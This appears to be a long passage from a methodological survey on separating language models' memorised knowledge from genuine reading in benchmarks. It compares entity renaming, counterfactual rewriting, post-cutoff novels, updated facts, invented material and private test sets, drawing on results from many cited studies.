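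According to the results section, accuracy was highest with the original names and dropped noticeably when the characters' names were swapped with each other. It rose again when the names were replaced with those of *Harry Potter* characters, Hollywood stars or Bollywood stars. This conflicts with the abstract, according to which accuracy falls with some substitutions, "particularly those with wide recognition". The results section is more reliable because it compares the versions directly, but it shows their accuracies only in a chart, without stating the numbers.

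Gupta suggests that models benefit from names they know well. Another possibility is that the swapped names conflicted with what the models remembered. If the culprit, Windibank, is renamed Draco Malfoy instead of Sherlock Holmes, no character in the story is called Windibank, so remembering the culprit's name is less likely to mislead the model.

Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how often the models named the original culprit in the swapped stories. Gupta reports neither this nor a closed-book run. The recovery with famous names doesn't prove that the models were reading the stories, because they may have recognised the plot and worked out who now had the culprit's role.

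*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* provides newer evidence from fiction. Its questions concern scenes from *Empresses in the Palace*, a famous Chinese television drama about rivalry at court. For example, models have to say what a character really means by a polite remark. The researchers replaced the characters' names with two different sets of names but kept the characters' ranks, relationships and dialogue.

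| Model | Original names | First set of new names | Second set of new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 56.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5% | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.2% | 32.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 63.4% | 64.2% | 64.0% |

Qwen3.8-Max lost almost 10 points with either set of new names, so the drop probably wasn't due to an unlucky choice. It scored 6 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro with the original names, but the two averaged about the same with the new ones. Testing only on the original scenes would have made Qwen3.8-Max look clearly better at this task.

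The last row suggests that the altered questions were still answerable. The researchers had trained this version of Qwen3-8B on other questions about the same drama, and it did as well with the new names as with the originals. If replacement had made many of the questions unanswerable, its score should have fallen too. But the training could have taught it to rely on the dialogue and ignore the names, which would hide a loss of other useful information.

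The answers are interpretations of a scene, so a model can't answer by repeating a remembered name. Familiar names may still help, because a model that already associates one consort with scheming can more easily interpret her compliments. However, the scenes are short, and a novel would give the model much more text from which to learn what a character is like.

### Models that insist on the real answer

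A model can also lose points on an altered text by answering with real-world facts instead of what the text says. Yuan and colleagues noticed that models sometimes pointed out a factual error in the altered documents and gave the real-world answer. They consider this a failure to follow instructions, since the prompt told the models to answer only from the documents. They don't say how often it happened.

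One test shows how much a model's score can depend on what it already knows. A sentence naming the founder of modern physics was placed at 200 different points in a long text, and models had to give his name. In the altered version, the sentence named him as Ludwig Beethoven. LongChat-7B had a limit of 32,000 tokens, so when the text ran to 256,000 words, it could see the sentence at most about one time in eight. It still scored 85.75 with the original name, which it can't have achieved by reading the text. With Beethoven's name, it scored 7.00.

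ChatGLM3-6B had the same limit but scored 13.00 with either name, about what a model would get if it answered correctly only when it could see the sentence. But in the Chinese version of the test, it scored 58.23 with the original name and 8.50 with Beethoven, so the model seems to have relied on memory in Chinese but not in the other language. These results show that such reliance can happen, but each version has only one question, which is too few to tell how common it is.

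Models seem much less likely to answer from remembered facts when the replacement names are invented than when they belong to real people. Tighidet and colleagues examined models' wrong answers to reasoning questions whose correct answers had changed with the replacement. Depending on the model, between 1.0% and 3.2% of these wrong answers matched the original answer, so almost none of the mistakes were remembered facts. A text about an invented person doesn't contradict anything in a model's training data, as a text describing Beethoven as a physicist would.

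Memory may still have had a considerable effect on the original scores despite this low rate. An unfamiliar name doesn't prompt a model to recall the original answer, so the model may have relied on memory with the real names and made an ordinary reading mistake without them. Tighidet and colleagues raise this possibility.

Accuracy also depended on the share of entities replaced. It fell as the share rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%, probably because a half-altered text still triggers the model's recall of the real subject while giving facts that conflict with it. If a tester renames only the main characters in a novel, a model could likewise score lower on it than on a fully altered version.

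## Separating removed leakage from added difficulty

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions about some well-known novels correctly, but only 68% after a tester changes the names. The model may have recalled the other 12% from training, but replacement can also make a test harder for a model that has never seen the books. The tester may have made mistakes, removed information that readers need, or chosen names that confuse the model. If the model recognises a book, its memory of the original may also conflict with the altered text and cause a wrong answer.

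### Editing errors and odd names

The simplest way to check for editing errors is to test human readers on the edited text. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a program to replace every occurrence of a question's answer in a short passage with another name, date or number. People then marked the words that answered the question. They marked the expected words in 91% of the original passages and in 82% of those where the substitute came from another question in the same dataset. Each figure is based on only 80 to 100 passages, but the 9-point fall is larger than any overall fall that Tighidet and colleagues measured in a model.

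*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which contradictory names lowered models' scores by 3 to 4 F1 points, but the substitution could also damage a passage's grammar, which can lower scores by itself.

Even a flawless replacement can lower the score if the new names are strange. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tried three kinds of substitute for the name that answered each question. The table shows how often BERT, trained on each test's own examples, gave exactly the right answer.

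| Names in the passage | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 73.4% |
| Taken from other answers in the same test | 56.8% | 59.0% |
| Taken mainly from public lists of real names | 54.9% | 50.4% |
| Random letters, such as "Uqlcs" | 49.5% | 25.4% |

All three substitutes remove the original name, so leakage can't explain the differences in scores between them. On TriviaQA, replacing names with random letters lowers BERT's score by 48 points in all, and about 34 of those come from using random letters instead of names from the same test. Current models probably handle odd names much better, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to them. But a tester who fills a novel with names like "Tavrille" should still measure how much the names themselves lower scores.

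### When memory contradicts the text

A memory conflict occurs when the text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In one example from Longpre and colleagues, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, the United States declares war on Germany in April 1917, and the altered passage replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan". A model that still answers "Germany" is relying on memory.

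Longpre and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly before the change and calculated a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 such questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. On questions like those the models were trained on, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that 2–15% memorisation remained even after every passage given to the model had been altered.

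The ratio leaves out the 30 other answers, which can also result from the conflict. Even a model that could only copy words from the passage gave neither the original nor the substitute answer at least 15% of the time, although it had answered all these questions correctly before the substitution. Another model read that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (it really means "the crazy chicken") and answered "the oiled bird". Some of the other answers were only scoring problems, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". Still, counting how often a model repeats the original answer will miss some of the errors caused by memory, so the low rates that Tighidet and colleagues found don't rule out interference.

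Recent models usually repeat a wrong answer that is stated plainly in the text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a single sentence containing a wrong answer, such as the wrong director of a film, and then asked the question. Over 450 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Llama 4 Maverick did so less often, for only 72% of the best-known subjects. When told to use only the document, all five models gave its answer essentially every time.

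Models accepted the contradicting sentence less often if they had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation. In that case, Claude accepted it 85.1% of the time, and the rate fell from 95.3% for obscure subjects to 71.7% for famous ones. Testers should therefore run the closed-book questions and the reading test in separate conversations.

A novel with renamed characters is a harder case than a single sentence because its plot, setting and style still fit the original characters. Jeripity Venkata argues that such mismatches make models less likely to accept the substituted names. The experiment didn't test this directly, since it used only short, confidently worded sentences.

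Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that the effect of a conflict between a passage and a model's beliefs depends on the kind of question. Conflict had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. But on multiple-choice questions that required some interpretation, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its beliefs in an implausible way than when it agreed with them, although the instructions in both cases were to ignore those beliefs. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. A model had rewritten the passages to make them implausible, so awkward writing may account for part of the loss. A sensible replacement map produces nothing so absurd and should cause less interference, but that interference is still more likely to affect a question about a character's motives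 than one about the colour of her dress.

The model that grades the answers can have the same problem. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommended treating toothache with motor oil and sandpaper. The tested model repeated this advice accurately, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. If a grader is stricter with altered answers, the score falls even when the tested model has read the passage correctly. Testers should have people regrade a sample of answers from both versions.

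### Predicting credit downgrades from anonymised calls

The best evidence on lost information comes from finance. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a retailer near bankruptcy, this suggests deepening trouble, but at a profitable technology company it may signal careful cost control. After anonymisation, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", so the reader can't tell them apart.

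To measure this loss without leakage of the outcome, they used 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024. GPT-4o-mini, whose knowledge cutoff was October 2023, estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within twelve months. It made estimates from the original transcript, a version with placeholders, and a version produced by entity neutering. The calls and the downgrades came after the cutoff, so the model can't have memorised what happened.

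The estimates from the original text predicted downgrades best. Companies whose estimate was one standard deviation higher were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, after allowing for industry, quarter and financial condition. The figure was 4.7 points with placeholders and 4.9 with neutering. When Wu and colleagues put the original and an anonymised estimate into the same regression, only the original helped predict downgrades.

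Wu and colleagues also checked whether memory had helped on older calls. If GPT-4o-mini had memorised some downgrades, its estimates should have been more accurate for calls from the year before the cutoff, but they were not. Many of the downgrades in the twelve months after those calls would have come too late for the model to know about, but the result was the same for predictions only three months ahead.

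How well a method hid the company had little to do with how much information it lost. GPT-4o-mini could still name 66.9% of the companies after placeholder replacement, but only 9.0% after neutering, yet both methods reduced predictive power by nearly the same amount. A tester therefore can't assume that a method that hides the company poorly has left the content intact.

To find out which details mattered, Wu and colleagues kept one type at a time and replaced the rest with placeholders:

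| Details kept | Increase in downgrade probability per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| All (original text) | 6.1 points |
| Numbers, including dates and amounts of money | 5.8 points |
| People and organisations | 5.8 points |
| Other names, such as products and laws | 5.1 points |
| Places | 4.9 points |
| None | 4.7 points |

Numbers and the names of people and organisations account for most of the signal. They are also the most common types of entity, so keeping either numbers or names leaves more of the transcript unchanged.

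### Different evidence and different readings

Wu and colleagues then examined what the model did differently with the anonymised text. They asked it to rate each call on the ten factors S&P uses, such as liquidity and competitive position, and to support each rating with an exact quotation.

After anonymisation, the model often cited different evidence. It gave nearly as many ratings for competitive position as before, but only 34% of the original ratings kept the same supporting passage with placeholders, and 30% with neutering. Wu and colleagues call this evidence displacement. Some of it may be ordinary variation between runs. A second run on the unaltered transcripts would show whether it is.

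In other cases the model quoted the same passage but judged it differently, which they call interpretive distortion. The model generally became more pessimistic with placeholders, and its average risk ratings for cash flow, capital structure, financial policy and liquidity rose by about three to four percentage points.

To divide the loss between the two, Wu and colleagues built four combined risk scores. One used the original evidence and readings, one changed only the evidence, one changed only the readings of shared passages, and one changed both. They measured how much of the variation in downgrades each score explained (its adjusted R²) and calculated:

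loss from displaced evidence = ½ × [(R² original − R² new evidence) + (R² new readings − R² both)]

The first bracket is the loss from changing the evidence while the readings stay the same, and the second is the loss from changing it after the readings have changed. Averaging them avoids favouring either order. Displaced evidence accounted for 40.6% of the loss with placeholders and 41.3% with neutering. The rest came from reading the same evidence differently.

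They also propose a measure of how much anonymisation has disturbed a particular document, the anonymisation gap:

gap = |A/ρ − R|

The gap is |A/ρ − R|, where R is the model's score for the original document and A is its score for the anonymised one, both in standard deviations from their averages. ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, about 0.9 here. Dividing by ρ corrects for the tendency of anonymised scores to be closer to average than the corresponding original scores. If R is 1 and A is 0.45, the gap is |0.5 − 1| = 0.5. When the gap was one standard deviation larger, the anonymised score's association with downgrades was about 37% weaker with placeholders and 24% weaker with neutering.

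The gap can be calculated without knowing the outcomes, but it measures only how much the two scores disagree. On documents from before the cutoff, the scores may also disagree because anonymisation has removed some leakage.

### From forecasts to reading tests

The same pattern appeared with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and with other predictions, though the size of the loss varied. The link between a call's tone and the company's share price weakened by only about 6%, compared with 20% to 23% for downgrades. The 41% and 59% figures therefore come from one forecasting task and can't be assumed to hold for a reading test.

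Forecasting also differs from reading in what counts as useful information. GPT-4o-mini's training data didn't include downgrades after its cutoff, but given a company's name, the model could still use what it had learned about that company's debts or reputation. Wu and colleagues treat this as legitimate context, which it is for a forecast, but it is leakage in a test of how well a model reads one document. Some of what they call information loss would therefore be what a reading test tries to remove.

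The effect on questions that require judgment does carry over. Replacing a company's name does no harm when a question asks how many people it laid off, but the model may need to know what sort of company it is to judge whether the layoffs suggest distress. In a novel, replacements that are ordinary names of the same type should remove less of this context than the labels in this experiment did.

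Testers can also copy the request for quotations. If the model cites the scene with the torn dress in both versions but answers correctly in only one, the replacement has affected how it reads the scene. If it cites a different chapter in the version with new names, those names may have made the right passage harder to find.

### Altering documents the model has never seen

To separate leakage from difficulty, the tester needs to replace entities in the same way in documents the model was not trained on. Memory can't help the model with those documents, so any fall in its scores on them must come from the replacement. *XL²Bench* and SeedRG lacked this control, and Tighidet and colleagues deliberately chose famous subjects for all their texts.

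Suppose the tester adds a group of novels published after the model's cutoff and gets these results:

| Novels | Original names | New names | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed (published before the cutoff) | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Unexposed (published after it) | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

effect linked to exposure = fall for exposed novels − fall for unexposed novels = 12 − 4 = 8 points

The 4 points are an estimate of how much editing errors, lost information and odd names lower scores. If replacement made the exposed novels harder by the same amount, the other 8 points depend on the model having seen them. The groups don't need to start with the same score, because even if the older novels are easier to read, that alone wouldn't make their scores fall further.

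An experiment on short questions shows that the result can be misleading without a control. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared scores on original and reworded questions. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description, models with no deliberate exposure to the test scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. Scores fell just as much for models trained on the test's questions, because the rewording had made HellaSwag harder for all the models.

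A tester might instead compare models that could have seen a document with models that could not. Xiao and Cheng tried this with 12 models and 11 tests, but for nine of the tests, no model was old enough to be unexposed. In a set of 69 models, the few unexposed ones were old and weak, so the comparison mixed the effect of exposure with differences in ability. Testing one model on two groups of documents avoids this problem.

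As with closed-book comparisons, a document's publication date isn't enough to determine which group it belongs in. Closed-book runs and name cloze can help sort the documents.

### Lost help and new interference

The 8 points still mix two effects. Changing the names takes away some of the help that the model got from memory, and it can also make memory a source of error:

8 points = help with the original names − help that remains + new interference

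For example, memory might have added 10 points to the original score and, after the change, still add 3 while causing 1 point of new errors. The score would then drop by 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 points. It would also drop by 8 if memory had added only 4 points, all of which disappeared, and new interference removed another 4. Leakage inflated the original score by 10 points in the first case and 4 in the second, so the drop is neither a maximum nor a minimum for the inflation.

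Leakage can still help a model a lot after the questions are changed. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on 100 questions from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the exact wording of those questions, relative to questions left out of the training, and by 19 points on rewordings that the models had never seen. Comparing the original questions with the rewordings would have revealed only about 6 of the 25 points. They estimate the share of the gain that this comparison would miss at 76%, with a wide margin of error from 50% to 113%. Renaming should remove more of the help than rewording did here when the answer is a character's name.

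Several results can narrow down how much of the fall comes from interference and how much from losing the help of memory. Wrong answers that give a character's original name are direct evidence of interference, although they don't capture all of it. If the extra fall occurs only on questions whose answers have changed, it could be either lost help or interference, but if it also occurs on questions whose answers stay the same, recalling the old answer can't be the whole explanation. The closed-book score gives a separate estimate of how much memory helped with the original names. If that estimate is 4 points and the comparison gives 8, interference is a likely reason for the difference.

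### Are the two groups equally hard to alter?

The comparison works only if replacement would make both groups equally harder for a model that had never seen the books. A Victorian novel with a hundred characters, real streets and jokes about surnames is harder to alter than a recent thriller with ten characters. If the changes alone lower scores by 6 points on the old books and 4 on the new ones, then 2 of the 8 points come from the editing rather than exposure.

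Singh warns that exposed and unexposed examples may also differ in difficulty, format and popularity. The tester should match exposed and unexposed novels by length, number of characters, period and setting, and by the share of questions whose answers are names. A new historical novel is a better match for *Mrs Dalloway* than a new space opera. The same person or program should write the replacement maps for both groups, preferably without knowing which group each book is in.

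The different starting scores can matter too. The score on the unexposed novels fell 4 points from 70, a loss of 5.7% of the correct answers. If replacement caused the same percentage loss on the exposed novels, it would lower their score by 4.6 points instead of 4, and the effect linked to exposure would be 7.4 points. This hardly changes the conclusion here, but it could if one group started at 95% and the other at 50%.

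To test the assumption, researchers can give the original novels to one group of readers and the altered versions to another, choosing people who don't know the books. If alteration lowers scores by about 4 points for both the old and the new books, it probably adds the same difficulty to both. If it lowers scores by 9 points for the old books and 4 for the new, the editing accounts for most of the 8-point result. Testing a model with little knowledge of the old novels is cheaper, but names that wouldn't trouble a person may lower its scores.

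### How certain is the difference?

A single replacement map may contain an unlucky name or a mistake that affects dozens of questions. Yan and colleagues therefore made five altered versions of each test, and Tighidet and colleagues made ten of each text. Even two or three maps per novel would show how much the score depends on the choice of names. Averaging scores across maps reduces the effect of a badly chosen name, but not of an error that every map shares, such as a nickname missing from the list of characters.

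The two versions of each novel should have the same questions. Tighidet and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, CofCa, for using different questions for its real and fictional texts, because this alone could explain the difference in scores. With the same questions, the tester can calculate the drop in score for each novel and then average the drops.

The margin of error should also be based on novels, because questions about the same book aren't independent. A common method is to draw novels at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original group. The tester calculates the sample's average fall, then repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages gives the interval. To compare exposed and unexposed novels, the tester draws from each group separately and subtracts one average from the other each time.

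Suppose there are 20 novels in each group and the falls in score vary between novels with a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is then about 6 points, so if the observed difference is 8 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14. With 80 novels in each group, the range narrows to about 5 to 11.

These ranges assume that the difficulty added by replacement lowers scores equally in each group. Opoku and Banahene propose stating how much these drops might differ and widening the range by that amount at both ends. If they could differ by 3 points, the range with 20 novels becomes −1 to 17, and the test no longer shows that exposure had an effect. With 80 novels, it becomes 2 to 14. The allowance is a judgment, so testers should choose it before seeing the results and report how larger and smaller allowances change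 the range.

Testers who mainly want to compare models should also check whether the ranking changes. If all the models have memorised a test to a similar degree, their scores can be too high without changing their order. Xiao and Cheng found almost no change in the order of 47 public models when they reworded four tests, and no model moved more than three places. Two models that researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 10 and 17 places on the reworded version. But the public models are now old, and rewording leaves much of the advantage from leakage in place, so the stable order doesn't prove that leakage affected them all similarly.

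Changing all the names and numbers had a similarly small effect on the ranking of the nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested. The only change was that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved ahead of OLMo-3-7B-Think, which had lost the most points.

The new names can also change how models rank. On TriviaQA, two older models, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, scored 78.6% and 79.1% with the original names, but 35.6% and 51.9% with random letters. Yan and colleagues attribute SpanBERT's advantage mainly to its training to fill in whole missing phrases, which they say made it less sensitive to unfamiliar names. If two models swap places after replacement, the tester should check whether they also swap on the unexposed documents. If they do, leakage probably isn't the reason.

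## When to change the facts, use new documents or keep the test private

If testers rename Clarissa Dalloway, a model that recognises the novel can still answer from memory that she mends her dress before her party. To prevent this, testers can change the fact itself, use a document the model has never seen, or invent one. They can also keep the questions and answers private, which guards against item contamination but doesn't stop the model from using its memory of the novel.

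### Changing the facts

Counterfactual rewriting makes the remembered answer wrong. If Clarissa mends a shawl in the altered novel, a model that answers "her dress" gets no credit. But the tester also has to change the passages about how the dress got torn and what she wears that evening, or the book will contradict itself.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, automated this kind of rewriting for four tests, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They first checked for leakage by asking models the questions without the documents. GPT-4o correctly answered 41% of the questions from HotpotQA, 35% of those from 2WikiMultihopQA and 27% of those from MuSiQue, a newer test whose questions also require combining facts from several articles. All nine models in this comparison did worst on MuSiQue.

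In a second check, GPT-4o rewrote each question to contradict the original, but the documents stayed the same. The models could reply "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the contradictory HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o did so for 18%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to memory. But the documents contained the original answer, so a model could also have assumed that the question had a mistake in it and answered the original question instead.

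When questions from 2WikiMultihopQA were reworded without changing their meaning, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 83% to 50%, GPT-4o's stayed at 72%, and Phi-4's rose from 63% to 80%. Leakage can't explain Phi-4's 17-point rise, so the rewording must have affected scores in other ways.

According to the paper's pseudocode, the program flags a question as leaked if DeepSeek-R1 answers it correctly without the document, gets the reworded version wrong, or gives the original answer to the contradictory version. A question can therefore count as leaked just because it is hard. This rule flagged between 61% and 81% of the questions in each test, but those figures don't measure the share the model had memorised.

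The program then rewrites the flagged questions' evidence as follows:

1. DeepSeek-R1 answers the reworded question and quotes the sentences it relied on.
2. A search program uses the question, answer and reasoning together to find the most similar parts of the document.
3. DeepSeek-R1 tries to answer from those parts alone. If it fails, the search starts again.
4. A model proposes a plausible wrong answer and changes the evidence to support it, leaving unrelated details alone. It writes several versions.
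5. The program scores the versions and puts the one with the highest score into the document.

The score uses perplexity (PPL), which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

score = PPL(question) − PPL(question given the rewritten evidence)

It isn't clear that the formula measures how strongly a passage conflicts with what the model learned in training, although Fang and colleagues say a higher score means a stronger conflict. The first term is the same for every version, so the program picks the version that makes the question least surprising. A passage can do that without contradicting anything the model learned.

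The rewritten tests were harder, whatever the formula selects. To see how much the choice of false answer mattered, Fang and colleagues also had a model make up a random alternative answer for each HotpotQA question and rewrite the evidence to match. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Original | Random false answer | False answer meant to conflict with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 50% | 42% |
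| GPT-4o | 69% | 49% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 47% | 41% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60% | 43% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 42% | 48% |
| Average of all ten models | 60.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |

(The researchers call these scores exact match, but they can't be using the usual definition. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Phi-4 has an exact match of 63% and an F1 of 23%, although every exact match has an F1 of 1. They may be counting any answer that contains the reference.)

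A tester who wants to measure reading should use an ordinary false answer, such as a different city, rather than one chosen to conflict with the model's memory. A random false answer already makes the remembered answer wrong. Fang and colleagues conclude that the conflicting version, which in one illustration changes Dubai to Mars, is better at preventing models from answering from memory. Scores do fall about 5 points further on that version, but more likely because it is harder, since selecting for conflict selects for text that models are less likely to accept.

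Even the 15-point fall with random answers may not be entirely due to leakage. Fang and colleagues didn't rewrite documents that the models had never seen, and they don't report testing the rewritten questions on people. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 23% to 33% after rewriting, perhaps because the new sentences stated the answer more plainly.

The method suits questions whose answers depend on a few sentences. It is much less suitable for a question such as why Clarissa married Richard, because half the novel is relevant to the answer.

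### Using books published after the cutoff

A new novel avoids these problems because nobody has to alter it. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) used new novels for NoCha, the test in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. They had shown GPT-4-Turbo excerpts from the "fake novels" that Zhang and colleagues made for ∞Bench, and it identified the original books and the changed names. They don't report how often it did so, but this is direct evidence that changing the main names didn't hide those books.

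NoCha covers 63 novels from 2023 and 2024, plus four classics. Readers who already knew the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same point. For Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, for example, one claim says that a character can't work out what kind of portal a key opens, and the other says that she can. The model sees the whole book with one claim at a time and gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. A model that calls every claim true would be right on half of them but score zero. Random guessing would score 25%.

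GPT-4o did best, judging 55.8% of pairs correctly. Human readers agreed with the reference labels on 148 of 152 single claims, so the claims were clear to people who had read the books. The pairs cost only $3,330, including checks, because the annotators had already read the novels for pleasure. Running the commercial models cost more, about $8,000. Using new books may also lead to refusals. Two Gemini models refused about 48% of the prompts, probably because the books were in copyright.

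The protection weakens as developers train new models. Claude Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff in June 2026, so every novel in the original NoCha is old enough to be in its training data, along with reviews and summaries. Karpinska and colleagues keep the main set of claims private and promised to add books. A copy of the project's web page, *Genie Lamp A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, lists 164 more pairs from 13 books, added in November 2024. Those books had been published by then, so they are also old enough to be in the model's training data. A test like this needs new novels every year, which makes scores from different years hard to compare because the books differ.

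### Writing new questions about old books

Writing new questions is easier than finding new novels. For *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write prequels, which are invented events from characters' lives before the start of a novel, for 13 novels including *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *Rebecca*. People who had read the books several times then spent about ten minutes on each of 795 prequels, marking it as consistent with the novel or not. In a simple example from the annotators' instructions, which uses a book outside the 13, a prequel has Eustace Scrubb of the Narnia books born in London, but in the novel he was born in Cambridge. Most of the prequels in the test are harder, and 88% require evidence from more than one part of the book.

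No model could have seen these prequels in training, so the test had no item contamination when it was new. Source exposure was still likely, because the novels are among the most widely read in the world. On 100 of the prequels, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 68.7% of the time without any text from the novel and 63.3% of the time with 40 retrieved excerpts (about 20,000 tokens in all). Guessing gives 50%, and people got 82%.

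If a model does no better with the text than without it, its score is very weak evidence of how well it reads. The excerpts were only a small part of each book, so the whole novel might have helped more. The excerpts did help some weaker models. On the full set, GPT-4o's average F1 for the two labels rose from 57.8 to 62.9 with excerpts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65.1 to 60.7. PRELUDE may therefore be a reasonable test of reasoning about familiar books, but it is a poor way to separate reading from memory.

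Yu and colleagues argue that their test, PRELUDE, will stay reliable for longer than NoCha. GPT-4o correctly judged 80.2% of the claims in NoCha's public sample from memory alone, but only 56% of PRELUDE's prequels. The comparison is unfair to NoCha because its public sample consists of classics, which Karpinska and colleagues expected models to know from the start. The 80.2% therefore doesn't show that the newer novels had leaked. PRELUDE will also become less reliable over time. Models may learn the published prequels and their labels, and a model that remembers more of *Rebecca* can judge even an unpublished prequel better.

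### Using facts that changed after the cutoff

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to update its questions. The program searches Wikidata for facts that changed after a model's cutoff, such as the footballer Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023. It then finds a version of a Wikipedia article from after the change, checks that the summary mentions both the player and the new club, and fills in a question template. It adds up to seven unrelated articles to make the prompt longer. People who checked a sample judged about 97% of the answers correct.

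Most of the 12 models did worse on facts from after their cutoffs. Wu, Pan and colleagues conclude that leakage had inflated the earlier scores. It probably had, but the later questions also create a memory conflict. A model that learned in training that Messi plays in Paris may give that outdated answer, and counterfactual rewriting creates the same problem. In the multiple-choice version, Mistral-Nemo chose the correct answer 91.0% of the time on the earlier questions and 85.5% on the later ones, while its choice of the outdated answer rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. So most of its new errors came from old knowledge. A fact with no earlier version, such as the winner of a new prize, would avoid that problem.

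A fact can also appear in training data before its recorded start date. Messi announced his move in June 2023, weeks before the start date in Wikidata, so a model trained in between could have had the news in its training data.

All the questions in the published experiments date from 2022 to 2024, so current models could have learned the answers. Rerunning the program solves this and takes little effort. To compare several models fairly, the tester has to use facts that changed after the latest training cutoff among them. The method can't replace a test on novels, however, because its questions ask for single facts or short chains of facts.

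### Inventing the material

Testers who write their own documents don't have to wait for new events. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 sets of background material, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Some of the material is fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country. The experts also altered real material, for example by changing scientific definitions, and used new or specialised documents that models were unlikely to know.

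GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% of the tasks when given the material and under 1% without it. *ContextGuard* (2026), a later paper that uses the same test, gives the second figure as 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks.

The 0.9% pass rate is far lower than the closed-book scores on HotpotQA or NovelQA, partly because the scoring is strict. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a model must meet all of them. A model with an independent 75% chance of meeting each of 16 requirements would pass only about 1% of tasks. The low pass rate therefore shows that models can't complete the tasks from memory, but memory may still help them with parts of a task. Some of the material also isn't new, since one requirement is to give the production budget of a *Star Wars* film.

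Strict scoring also makes the 23.7% hard to interpret as a measure of reading. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. When it failed a task by one requirement, that requirement was usually a local rule, such as a prescribed label or order of steps, rather than a fact. Having the model list these rules before answering raised its score to 28.1%. Dou and colleagues give no human score, so it is unclear how well a careful reader would do.

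Experts spent about 20 hours writing each set of material and its tasks, or some 10,000 hours on the whole test. The prompts average about 10,400 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length of the books in NoCha. Few testers could afford to have experts invent documents as long as *Mrs Dalloway*. A language model could write them more cheaply, but people would have to check the plot for contradictions, and the result might be easier to follow than a real novel. The test's material is also public, so future models can learn it.

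### Keeping the test private

Keeping a test private slows this kind of ageing. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, describes Financial Touchstone, a test with 2,967 questions on 495 annual reports. Spörer kept the collection off the public web until its release so that models couldn't learn the questions and answers. Listed companies publish the reports, so keeping the collection private protects against item contamination but does almost nothing about source exposure. Each prompt also names the company and the year, which identifies the report for a model to recall.

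To look for leakage, Spörer compared accuracy by whether a search program had found the necessary parts of the report. Averaged over 20 models, accuracy was 77.9% when the program had found them and 12.0% on the 575 questions where it hadn't. If the models had memorised most of the answers, they would have done much better than 12.0%. But this isn't a closed-book score, since the models still had some text, and questions where the search failed may be harder in other ways. Four models with some of the latest cutoffs scored 20% to 29%. Spörer thinks they made better use of partial information but can't rule out leakage, partly because a different version of the grading model marked their answers.

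Accuracy was also slightly higher on reports from 2023 than on those from 2021. This difference is weak evidence about leakage, because most of these models were trained late enough to have seen reports from all three years. Asking the questions without the report text would be a simpler and stronger check.

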